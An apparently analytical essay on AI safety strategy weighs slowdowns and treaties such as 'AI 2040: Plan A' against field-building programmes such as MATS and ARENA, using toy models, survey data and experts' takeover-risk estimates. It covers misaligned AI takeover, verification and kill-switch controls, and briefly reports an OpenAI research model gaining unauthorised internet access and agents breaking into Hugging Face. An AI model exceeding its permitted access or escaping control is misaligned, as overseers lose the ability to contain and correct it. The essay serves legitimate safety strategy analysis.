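When the subproblems are equally hard, the extra year gains 6.6 points and the faster research gains 3.7. When one is ten times harder than the rest, the faster research gains slightly more, 1.4 points compared with 1.2. A sixth year does little for a fifty-year problem, and solving the other four isn't enough if that one remains unsolved. But doubling the speed on such a problem may be unrealistic, since research is often slow because nobody knows what to try.

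The value of a delay also depends on how much time is left. With only one year left, the chance of solving all five equally hard subproblems is 0.02 percent. A second year would raise it to only 0.4 percent, but ten extra years would raise it to 56 percent. With twenty years left, the chance is already 91 percent, and another year would add only 1.6 percentage points. A short delay is therefore of little use to someone who expects dangerous systems very soon, but a long one would help a great deal.

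In this model, a sixth year has the same effect as making every researcher 20 percent faster for five years. In practice, extra people cannot always replace extra time, because some work has to happen in sequence. For example, researchers cannot test whether a remedy survives the next generation of training until that generation exists. If each subproblem has two sequential stages, averaging two and a half years each, the sixth year adds 8.4 points instead of 6.6.

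Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks a few months would probably not be enough. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said that developers could not rely on finding and fixing each failure, because some misalignment might stay hidden until it was too late. They might have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything), and sometimes restart training with a different design. Safety measures may themselves take time. Kokotajlo doubted that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone, but thought a few years might be enough with help from trustworthy AI systems.

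### The 2022 case for moving researchers

*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, is the best-known argument for shifting people from alignment research to buying time. The three had been urging technically able people to work on the core alignment problem, but changed their minds. They estimated that about 20 percent of alignment researchers were working to buy time, and recommended raising that to 40 to 60 percent. For people who recruit and organise others, they recommended an increase from about 10 percent to 20 to 40 percent.

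Their argument relied partly on differences in talent. They thought the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who delays dangerous AI gives the extra time to everyone, including the best. They also expected more people to be good at buying time than at alignment research, because it requires clear writing, sound experiments and an understanding of how AI developers think, but fewer entirely new ideas.

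Larsen and colleagues distinguished between time gained early and time gained at the end, just before someone would have deployed a dangerous system. By the end, more researchers will be working on the problem, and they will know what kind of system they face and may have AI assistants. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of research with such assistants could be worth five to ten years without them. Some delays are therefore much better than others. If the most careful companies slow down now and lose their lead, they may gain time early but lose it at the end.

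In 2022, buying time mostly meant persuading people at AI companies. The follow-up post, *Ways to buy time*, prioritized talking to researchers building advanced AI, bringing them together with alignment researchers, and demonstrating alignment failures in existing models. It also suggested finding flaws in the alignment methods that companies planned to use. Much of this is technical work that can also be targeted research. For example, a deception test may help someone fix a model, and it also buys time if a worrying result makes a company wait. One of the projects featured in the post, led by Beth Barnes, later became METR.

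Linch, a commenter on the first post, objected that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. On a naive calculation, slowing the larger group would be about 100 times less efficient, so only people with an enormous comparative advantage should try.

One reply was that capabilities workers are an obstacle to both kinds of work, so their number doesn't affect the comparison. In a field of 300 people, the average member does about 0.33 percent of the field's yearly research. To do as much good by buying time, that person would have to delay dangerous AI by 0.33 percent of a year, or about 1.2 days.

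That reply sets the right target but doesn't show that anyone can reach it. Delaying 30,000 people by 1.2 days means cancelling roughly 100 person-years of work. Trying to do this by persuading one engineer at a time will almost certainly fail, as Linch's ratio suggests. But a single law or company decision can slow thousands of people at once, and covering 100 times as many people doesn't make it 100 times harder to pass. Opposition does grow, though, with the number of people whose jobs and investments are at stake. Another comment added that companies would gladly adopt a cheap alignment method, whereas nobody welcomes a request to stop.

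Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, raised a different objection in the discussion of *Ways to buy time*. Shah thought about half of the proposals would do harm if many people attempted them, because most would do them badly. Shah thought the other half were good ideas, but that safety teams inside AI companies were better placed to carry them out. Shah had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment, and only two had made one without clear flaws. A common flaw was failing to explain why future models would stop doing what users want when current ones seemed to do it.

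Shah expected mass outreach to spread mistaken beliefs about AI risk, with the most striking demonstration spreading further than the most accurate one. False beliefs might still create pressure to slow down, but Shah thought a strategy should not rely on them, since people who misunderstand a danger may demand useless protections. One commenter could not yet make a case that would convince Shah, but guessed that learning to do so would take one to three months. Shah agreed that people could learn but did not expect most of them to try.

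The first post's argument about talent seems to conflict with Shah's evidence. Larsen and colleagues wanted to move median researchers into outreach because fewer of them could do outstanding alignment work. If fewer than one in five can explain the problem properly, good outreach is scarce too. Shah's test was informal and used a small sample, but it is a reason for funders to support a few excellent advocates before they pay for a large campaign.

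### How much time each level of political will buys

Larsen and colleagues thought in 2022 that timelines depended mostly on how worried people at AI companies were and whether they had practical ways to respond. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took a wider view in a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describing how the situation would look at different levels of political will and guessing how likely AI systems would be to take over at each.

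| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time for safety | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which treats a longer American lead as a top priority | 1–3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its lead on safety | Up to about 9 months | 20% |
| D | A small group of staff inside the leading company | Almost none | 45% |
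| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

The risk falls by 30 points from plan E to plan D, although lead time hardly changes, and by another 25 points from D to C, with only a few extra months. Going from C to A adds more than nine years but removes just 13 points. On these figures, most of the benefit comes from having people who take the danger seriously and will use whatever time they have. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier model, in which a short delay near the end achieves almost nothing.

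The two patterns differ because Greenblatt's plans vary in more than lead time. A company that is willing to use up its lead on safety will also give safety teams more computing power, monitor its models more closely and accept a larger safety tax. Political will is itself a common cause, and lead time is one of its effects. The table therefore cannot show what an extra year would be worth if a company gained it by accident, for example through a chip shortage, and used it to improve capabilities.

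Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A from 7 percent to about 19 percent and left Plan D at 45 percent. The 7 percent figure would require a nearly ideal agreement. Even by the later estimates, political will could remove more than half of the risk.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Larsen later led a much more detailed proposal for buying time, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 with Greenblatt and Kokotajlo among its six authors. It describes an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the project presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast. The proposal is written as a story because the team thinks many policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

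In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo explained its four principles:

1. **Buy time.** Countries prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, and let research continue at a more ordinary pace.
2. **Make research transparent.** AI companies publish nearly everything about how they train models, while customers' conversations stay private.
3. **Spread AI widely.** More companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group has a monopoly.
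4. **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built under it, so that a new race doesn't start with far more computing power.

The plan depends on controlling chips, which are much harder to hide or copy than software. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario, describes how this would work. The United States proposes a deal in 2029, and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold. Each country sends inspectors to the other, and analysts compare the declarations with satellite images. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power.

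During that year, nobody trains new models. Existing models keep running in data centres fitted with devices that check for secret training. Research then resumes under the four principles. By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries pause again to work on alignment. They start building superintelligence carefully in 2040.

The equipment for verification would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Political agreement would be much harder. They report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimated the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the plan went ahead. He compared it to Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but considered every alternative worse.

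Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the plans in a supplement that Hamamoto summarises. The letters loosely follow Greenblatt's scheme, with an added plan C+, in which the United States regulates its own companies. "Takeoff" means the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates in the October version. For Plan A, this range is lower than the one in the interview.

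| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate US companies | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland puts much more weight on a long slowdown than Greenblatt did in 2025. The largest fall in risk in this table is the 22 points between plans B and A. But Lifland also estimates that Plan A would allow one million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 in a race, even though takeoff would last only about six times as long.

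The authors also disagree about the default outcome. Their estimates of takeover risk range from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Kokotajlo) in a race, but only from 19 to 30 percent under Plan A. Much of their disagreement about the value of buying time is therefore about how badly things will go without it.

These figures give a rough estimate of the value of advocacy. If a campaign moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, it would reduce the total risk by 0.47 points on Lifland's estimates and by 0.26 on Greenblatt's later ones. A funder could compare that reduction with the one expected from a targeted project, but would first need some reason to believe that the campaign could shift the odds of a treaty between the United States and China by a whole point, and nobody has good evidence on that.

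A campaign might also succeed only in part. Greenblatt says the plan is fairly robust to incomplete or poor implementation, since verification and strong transparency would help even if the rest failed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, that the scenario should probably have included serious domestic regulation before any deal with China. Such regulation may be easier to pass and could make a deal more likely. It might also slow Chinese companies, because much of their progress builds on American models.

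In August, the project published tentative proposals for buying time, including a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, a rule that companies devote perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to serving customers and 25 percent to transparent safety work, and a ban on using recent models to automate AI research. These measures would buy less time than a treaty, but only one government would have to agree to them.

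### A full shutdown and how long a deal would last

*AI 2040* also describes a Plan S, for "shut it all down", in which countries indefinitely stop advancing frontier AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers this option. In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026), Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future so far, but doubts that it would work as written. He thinks people who use AI systems to help with alignment would probably reach wrong answers, and would be unlikely to listen if the honest answer was to back off. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

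The AI Futures Project is less opposed to a shutdown than this might suggest. In the LessWrong discussion of its *AI 2040* scenario, one member said Plan S might even be better than Plan A. The project admits that Plan S is simpler, so inexpert regulators would find it harder to get wrong. It recommends Plan A because it expects any deal to break down eventually, and thinks a shutdown would plausibly collapse within about a decade. Alignment researchers would have made less progress by then, because they would have had only old models to study.

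Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, gives three reasons for hurrying in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

- Agreements between rivals do not last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran survived for barely two years.
- Inspectors might miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips. The project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them.
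- Training gets cheaper. If a university's computers could one day produce a dangerous system, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough.

These considerations suggest that a deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. How much they count against a shutdown depends on the annual chance of collapse. At 5 percent, an agreement has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. At 1 percent, those chances are 90 and 74 percent, which makes a thirty-year shutdown look much more realistic. Some international agreements do last that long, such as the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, which dates from the 1980s, but nobody could have gained a decisive military advantage by breaking that ban.

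A longer delay also requires a plan for using the time. In the LessWrong discussion, one supporter of a shutdown wanted to use it to make people more intelligent, so that a wiser generation could decide what to build. A member of the project replied that enhancement could not reach most of the population for at least 30 years, and that enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster. Someone from Lightcone, an organisation that had helped with the scenario, favoured a third option: heavily restricting the supply of computing power and accepting slower improvement in algorithms. That person thought this would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

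If alignment needs only a few years of work with capable AI systems, Plan A provides that time, and a shutdown would waste the period in which a deal holds. If the work would take human researchers several decades, or if they cannot trust what AI systems tell them about alignment, Plan A would end too soon. The best length for a slowdown therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

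### How a slowdown could make things worse

A deal that collapses could leave the world in more danger than no deal. Companies would keep making chips during a slowdown, so the next race would start with more of them. Tom Davidson, who studies AI strategy at the research organisation Forethought, compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI progress three times as fast, and 100 times as much might make it ten times as fast.

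Suppose the final stage before superintelligence would have taken a year, and a five-year deal increases the world's computing power 100-fold before it collapses. The final stage would then take about five weeks. Safety researchers would have gained five years but lost almost 11 months at the end. If time at the end is worth five to ten times as much, as Larsen and colleagues suggested, the loss is equivalent to four and a half to nine ordinary years, which could cancel the whole benefit. Plan A is less exposed to this problem than a shutdown that allows chip production to continue, because researchers would already be working with advanced AI during the deal.

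Plan A would make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each would have a kill switch that both the United States and China could use. As a cruder safeguard, America would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Kokotajlo considers this less likely to lead to war than missile strikes. But either government could wreck much of the world economy by using the kill switches, and the threat works only if each side believes the other would carry it out. Canadian voters might also object to hosting Chinese data centres put there so that the United States could seize them.

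Political will can also lead to policies that its supporters did not intend. Under plan B, the United States would merge its leading AI companies into a single project under the president and sabotage China's programme. The authors fear that governments might carry out the sabotage without the slowdown. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the scenario never considers a simple government takeover of the AI companies, even though American law might allow it and voters might like it. An official convinced that superintelligence is near could conclude that the government should own it.

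The authors rank concentrated power as the second most serious danger, after loss of control. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo gave the example of a chatbot with 100 million American users that secretly promotes its owner's favourite candidate. The plan relies on transparency and on rivals in several countries to prevent such abuses.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised that part of the plan. As thezvi reports, Barak contrasted it with the idea that safety means locking down information and giving frontier models only to AI companies, governments and chosen partners. Either approach can reduce one risk and raise another. Restricting a powerful model keeps it away from terrorists but leaves its power with a few institutions. Publishing training methods lets outsiders check them and helps rivals catch up, but it also helps anyone running a secret project.

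The same conflict came up on LessWrong, where one commenter wanted governments to ban the publication of new AI methods because someone might discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that the plan already includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, and that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Someone else asked what would happen if only American and Chinese officials knew such a method. Either government could then use it without the other finding out, and there would be nothing left to verify under the deal.

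A slowdown raises the chance of success on most technical subproblems, but it does not improve every condition they share. It could weaken institutions by concentrating power in them, or make governments more suspicious of each other. A funder needs to look at the particular measure, because a requirement to publish safety tests has few of these risks, while a law that lets one government decide who may build advanced AI could have many.

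Some critics reject buying time altogether because they do not think superintelligence is close. thezvi regards this as the strongest objection in one respect, and says anyone who believes it should oppose Plan A. The model of extra years supports that view. If researchers already have decades, another year adds little and the economic costs are large. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The argument for a costly treaty is much weaker for someone who expects that in 2050.

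### Time bought and lost in 2026

The first significant pauses at a leading AI company came in 2026. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains frontier models with no live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

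The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In the model with five subproblems and five years left, 25 extra days would raise the chance of overall success by 0.4 percentage points. This estimate is generous, since the first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training and its rivals kept working during both. A company that pauses alone uses up its lead, and it delays the arrival of dangerous AI only if nobody else gets there first. OpenAI mostly gained a chance to repair its containment, which may well have been worth more than the extra days.

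Progress elsewhere was speeding up. In November, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR, which had access to internal data, thought most of the increase probably came from AI systems helping with the research. Readers cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

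If the whole field doubled its pace, five remaining years would become two and a half. The chance of solving all five subproblems would then fall from 10.1 percent to 0.9 percent, a loss more than 20 times as large as the gain from OpenAI's pauses. If AI systems accelerated safety research by the same amount, the chance would not change. METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, so the effect on lead time could be much smaller than calculated here. But a slowdown of days cannot offset an acceleration of anything like that size.

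Political will grew during the year. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. The interviewer noted that Kokotajlo's team had raised its estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent, and cut its estimate for an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. None of this has yet produced a binding limit on how fast any company may develop AI.

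Kokotajlo suggested one such limit to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, as Hamamoto reports. The leading companies spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and Kokotajlo proposed cutting that to about 10 percent. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb implies that a fivefold cut in computing power would slow research by a little more than a factor of two. That would roughly cancel the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, if the rule still holds when AI systems do much of the research and if Congress could get every leading company to comply.

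## Building the field of researchers and institutions

Extra lead time is worth more when there are more good researchers to use it. Field-building means bringing people into AI safety, training them and creating organisations that can employ them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists fellowships, careers advice, workshops and university groups as examples. This work looks like a common cause because a new researcher can, in principle, work on whichever subproblem most needs help.

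A newcomer might start in a student reading group, learn practical machine learning on a short course, spend three months on a fellowship with an experienced mentor, and then get a job at a safety organisation. The field loses people at every stage. Some leave to make AI systems more capable. Each mentor has time for only a few people, and a skilled fellow may find nobody is hiring. Some participants would also have joined the field without any programme, so their work doesn't count as a benefit of the programmes.

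### What a year of field-building returns

Suppose a researcher gives up a year of research to run a training programme. The programme brings in 0.5 extra researchers, meaning people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. They are 60 percent as productive as the person who trained them, and they start two years from now. After T years, the programme has returned:

0.5 × 0.6 × (T − 2) = 0.3 × (T − 2) researcher-years

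In this invented example, running the programme takes one researcher-year. It returns 0.6 researcher-years within four years and 2.4 within ten, and breaks even after 5.3 years. On these numbers, someone who expects dangerous systems in four years should keep doing research, while someone who expects them in ten should run the programme. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Return after 4 years | Return after 10 years | Breaks even after |
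|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.3 years |
| New researchers start after one year | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.3 years |
| 10 percent of them leave each year | 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.1 years |
| They are 30 percent as productive | 0.3 | 1.2 | 8.7 years |
| The programme adds 0.2 people, not 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 10.3 years |

If 30 percent of the new researchers left each year, the programme would never repay its cost.

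A programme can also help people who would have joined anyway to start sooner. Starting one such person a year earlier adds 0.6 researcher-years, while a new recruit adds 1.2 within four years and 4.8 within ten. An earlier start of one year is therefore worth half as much as a new recruit if four years remain, and an eighth as much if ten years remain.

The formula also treats every year of research as equally useful. Larsen and colleagues argued that time near the end is worth more. If the last of four years counts five times as much as each of the others, the programme's return rises from 0.6 to 1.8, and field-building is the better investment even on a short horizon. This result depends on the newcomers still being useful in that last year, when AI systems may do much of what junior researchers do now.

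### Who would have come anyway

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety, takes an optimistic view of this work. Bergal argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety almost doubles their own lifetime impact. Bergal's team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, thinks such persuasion is fairly easy. It also thinks people can become useful quickly, and that even some university students can do so in under a year.

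The main evidence is the funder's 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty percent listed something that Bergal's team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers, and a quarter listed a university group. Bergal warns that the funder found some respondents through field-building organisations, and that people may have thought of its grantees because it was asking. The survey also mostly captures influences from 2020 to 2022. It covers only people who stayed in the field, so a student group could appear in many answers even if most of its members went into finance.

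MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of the 46 percent who replied, 78 percent were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. Because the rest didn't reply, the share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 36 to 90 percent. More recently, MATS has reported that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10 percent have co-founded AI safety startups.

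These figures measure who stayed in the field, so a programme that admitted only people certain to enter the field anyway could score 100 percent while changing nothing. In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni to estimate its effect. Seventy-eight percent said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, which leaves its effect on those publications quite uncertain. Ten percent said it had sped up publication by more than six months. Thirty percent would have taken part without a stipend, which means many of them were already keen.

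A later MATS survey, from 2025, received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people cited better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analysis treats these results as an upper bound on impact because successful alumni are more likely to reply. Impact also depends on the kind of help, since better skills make a researcher more productive, but if the number of jobs is fixed, a stronger CV mostly changes who gets them.

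ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches the machine learning skills used in safety research. According to its own evaluation of the summer 2026 course, 26 people finished, from 571 applicants. Six had full-time safety jobs arranged, all confirmed before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because of the course. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", though neither person had been hired when the course ended. Thirteen more were applying for jobs or planning to, so the final number of placements could be higher.

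Participants' average rating of their own skill at testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. They guessed that learning the whole course alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, so the course saved each of them about four and a half weeks, or a little over two years in total. One participant said the real benefit was that the structure and motivation made the learning happen at all. If that is typical, the estimate of time saved is too low, but a survey on the last day of a course that people enjoyed is weak evidence either way.

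### A comparison nobody has published

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes and found that none had published results for a comparison group, and that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The programmes all score their applicants, reject most of them, and keep their contact details, so they could compare the people they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected.

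MATS would be well placed to try this. For its summer 2026 programme, it received about 2,200 applications, advanced roughly 600 applicants to a final stage where mentors ranked them, and made about 120 offers. Suppose that two years later, 80 percent of the 60 accepted applicants closest to the cutoff are working in AI safety, compared with 60 percent of the 60 rejected applicants closest to it. The programme's effect would then be 20 percentage points, or about 20 extra researchers for every 100 fellows. Comparing groups of this size would detect a 20-point effect about two times in three, but a 10-point effect only about one time in four, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts.

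The comparison would be imperfect. Rejected applicants may join another fellowship, which would make MATS look less useful than it would if compared with no fellowship at all. A fellow may also get a job that a rejected applicant would otherwise have had, which would make MATS look more useful than it is. The comparison would still be much better evidence than asking alumni what they would have done without MATS.

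MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards AI safety and security research, but in *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement posted in September, it describes its understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst will estimate the value of one more fellow and one more mentor, measured by counterfactual impact.

### What it costs to add a researcher

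According to MATS, each fellow in its summer 2026 programme received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals, travel and a research manager. ARENA's course is shorter and cheaper. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant to ARENA of £817,200, or about $1 million. That would be about $38,000 per person if it covered a single group of 26, and less if it covered several courses.

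The cost of adding a researcher to the field depends heavily on how many would have joined anyway. If a fellowship costs $60,000 per person in total and half of its fellows would otherwise have worked on something else, each extra researcher costs $120,000. If only a tenth would have worked on something else, each costs $600,000. A funder might be able to hire an experienced researcher for a year or more with $600,000.

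*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* is an attempt to estimate these returns formally. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned the model and used it to compare a ten-day programme for high-school students, a summer course for undergraduates and a student group at a top university. The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which give more weight to the work of better researchers.

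Such a model requires a guess about how able each programme's participants will be. One reader commented on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* that every ability setting in the code was equal to one, and asked where a tenfold difference under discussion came from. In the simple formula above, the return is ten times as large if new researchers are ten times as productive. An error in the guess could easily reverse a comparison between two programmes, so the model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for choosing between programmes.

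### Mentors, managers and founders

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented junior applicants but a severe shortage of senior people to supervise them. Organisations respond by hiring only people who can work almost independently. They also rely on references from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire would be too damaging. Fellowships help by letting a potential employer watch someone work for several months, although some interviewees thought three months was too short to identify a truly independent researcher.

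*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6 percent, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had senior titles. The sample is small and leaves out the leading AI companies and any jobs that employers fill privately.

The training pipeline itself needs every stage to work, so improving the wrong stage may achieve little. If programmes train 300 people a year and organisations can hire only 200, training another 50 gives employers a better choice of applicants but adds no researchers, whereas starting an organisation with room for ten adds ten.

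Some evidence suggests that the problem is not a simple shortage of mentors. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post by one of MATS's leaders, reports that applications to be a mentor were growing 1.5-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing 1.25-fold. MATS accepted only 27 percent of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme. But many of those it rejected may not have been good enough, and advising a fellow for a few months takes much less time than managing an employee for years. Alumni in the 2024 survey got the least from mentors who were very busy or inexperienced.

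Recruiting experienced people would relieve this shortage directly. Participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most management and operations jobs within weeks. By contrast, the judgement and contacts that senior jobs require take years to acquire. Suppose a year of recruiting brings in only 0.2 experienced people, but they start after six months and are as productive as the recruiter. The return is then 0.2 × (T − 0.5) researcher-years, or 0.7 after four years and 1.9 after ten, compared with 0.6 and 2.4 for the junior programme. The two returns are equal at five years, before counting any junior people the experienced recruits could supervise.

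Senior researchers who are new to alignment might take much longer to become useful than senior managers would. Employers still want junior people for some work. MATS found that technical teams most wanted "iterators", who can run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. It argued that the field might gain more from people who can set new agendas, and most of the technical organisations expected to value these people more within two years.

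*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers too much status and the people who build organisations too little. Founders multiply what others can do, but the people who worry about AI risk tend to be cautious and theoretical, and are often not the type to start companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is the most often cited example of what a founder can build. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in Bergal's post that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". If one fellow in a hundred starts an organisation like that, the average across all fellows will be a poor guide to a programme's value, because so much of that value depends on a few people.

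One critic replied that the best safety organisations had founders who also wrote a great deal and had their own understanding of the problem. Businesses find out from their customers whether they are useful, whereas a safety organisation can grow for years without helping. The critic expected young founders to end up making training environments only vaguely related to safety and selling them to AI companies. The post's author knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, and about 150 organisations promoting AI safety. The critic expected many more of these startups, because the business had only recently become so profitable.

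Bergal wants many of the next hires at Apollo, METR, Anthropic's safety teams and similar employers to build training organisations instead. That would take capable people away from employers that already lack future supervisors. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Bergal that people who could do this should strongly consider it, but did not know how many could. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, agreed that the field does too little of this work but put more emphasis on researchers spending part of their time on it. Starting part-time seems safer, since a researcher who mentors one day a week can stop if it isn't working. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 fellowship.

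### Fellowships as a route into AI companies

One respondent to a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders thought most fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies, which they considered fine but not enough. Companies benefit when someone else trains and assesses potential staff, but they could afford to pay for this themselves. If a company has a fixed number of safety jobs, a fellowship can help it hire stronger candidates but cannot add to the number of jobs. Some of the larger organisations that MATS interviewed had the capacity to grow but were held back by limits on staff numbers.

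Company jobs may still be among the most useful, because researchers there can work on the leading models and help get a method adopted. MATS's interviewees said that putting a safety method into a commercial model without making the model worse at coding or following instructions is a separate job from research. People can learn that job only inside the companies, which mostly fill it with engineers they already employ. A fellowship is therefore a better route into company research than into this other work, which determines whether a method reaches users.

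Other fellows go on to make AI more capable. In the 2024 survey, 1.4 percent of MATS alumni described their work that way. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, writing as a member of MATS, later put the ratio at eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities. That is a rate of capabilities work several times higher than the survey found, perhaps because alumni who left safety were less likely to answer the survey, or because later fellows made different choices.

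Whether eight to one is good enough depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does. Another commenter imagined 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, capabilities researchers would outnumber safety researchers by seven to one instead of ten to one. By that reasoning, a programme is acceptable even if many of its participants go into capabilities work, because safety researchers are so outnumbered to begin with. But if dangerous systems arrive sooner, a better ratio may not make up for the lost time. A third commenter added that making current models more reliable can also speed up capabilities, in which case some people the survey counted as safety researchers should be counted as capabilities researchers.

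The most serious example is the possibility, discussed by several commenters, that efforts to get people interested in AI risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One commenter argued that if so, field-building has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for those companies should also credit it with creating a movement that takes catastrophic risks seriously, and that the world would be less prepared without it. Bergal also made a point that is more relevant to a funder today, which is that she expects field-building to speed up AI much less in future because the industry now attracts enormous interest on its own.

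### Whether newcomers spread out or crowd together

Field-building helps with every subproblem only if the new researchers work on all of them. Suppose 100 people work on each of four popular subproblems, each of which takes five years on average to solve. Ten people work on a fifth, which takes fifty years only because so few people work on it. If dangerous systems arrive in five years, the chance of solving all five is 1.5 percent. Field-builders then recruit 82 people, which makes the field 20 percent larger.

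| Where the 82 newcomers work | Chance of solving all five |
|---|---|
| Only on the four popular subproblems | 2.3% |
| On all five, in the existing proportions | 2.7% |
| Only on the neglected subproblem | 9.6% |

If the 82 newcomers joined subproblems in the existing proportions, only two would work on the neglected one. Directing the newcomers there gains about seven times as much as keeping those proportions. The example assumes that progress is proportional to the number of people, which may not hold for a subproblem that lacks ideas as well as researchers.

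The alumni surveys from MATS and ARENA classify people by job rather than by subproblem, so they do not show the amount of crowding. But there are reasons to expect it. Mentors choose fellows to help with the mentors' current research, and employers want people who can contribute to existing agendas. The main taught weeks of ARENA's course cover how to study a model's internal workings, train models by reinforcement learning, and test them. Those skills are most obviously useful for detecting misalignment and making trained behaviour robust, and much less so for getting developers to adopt methods that work.

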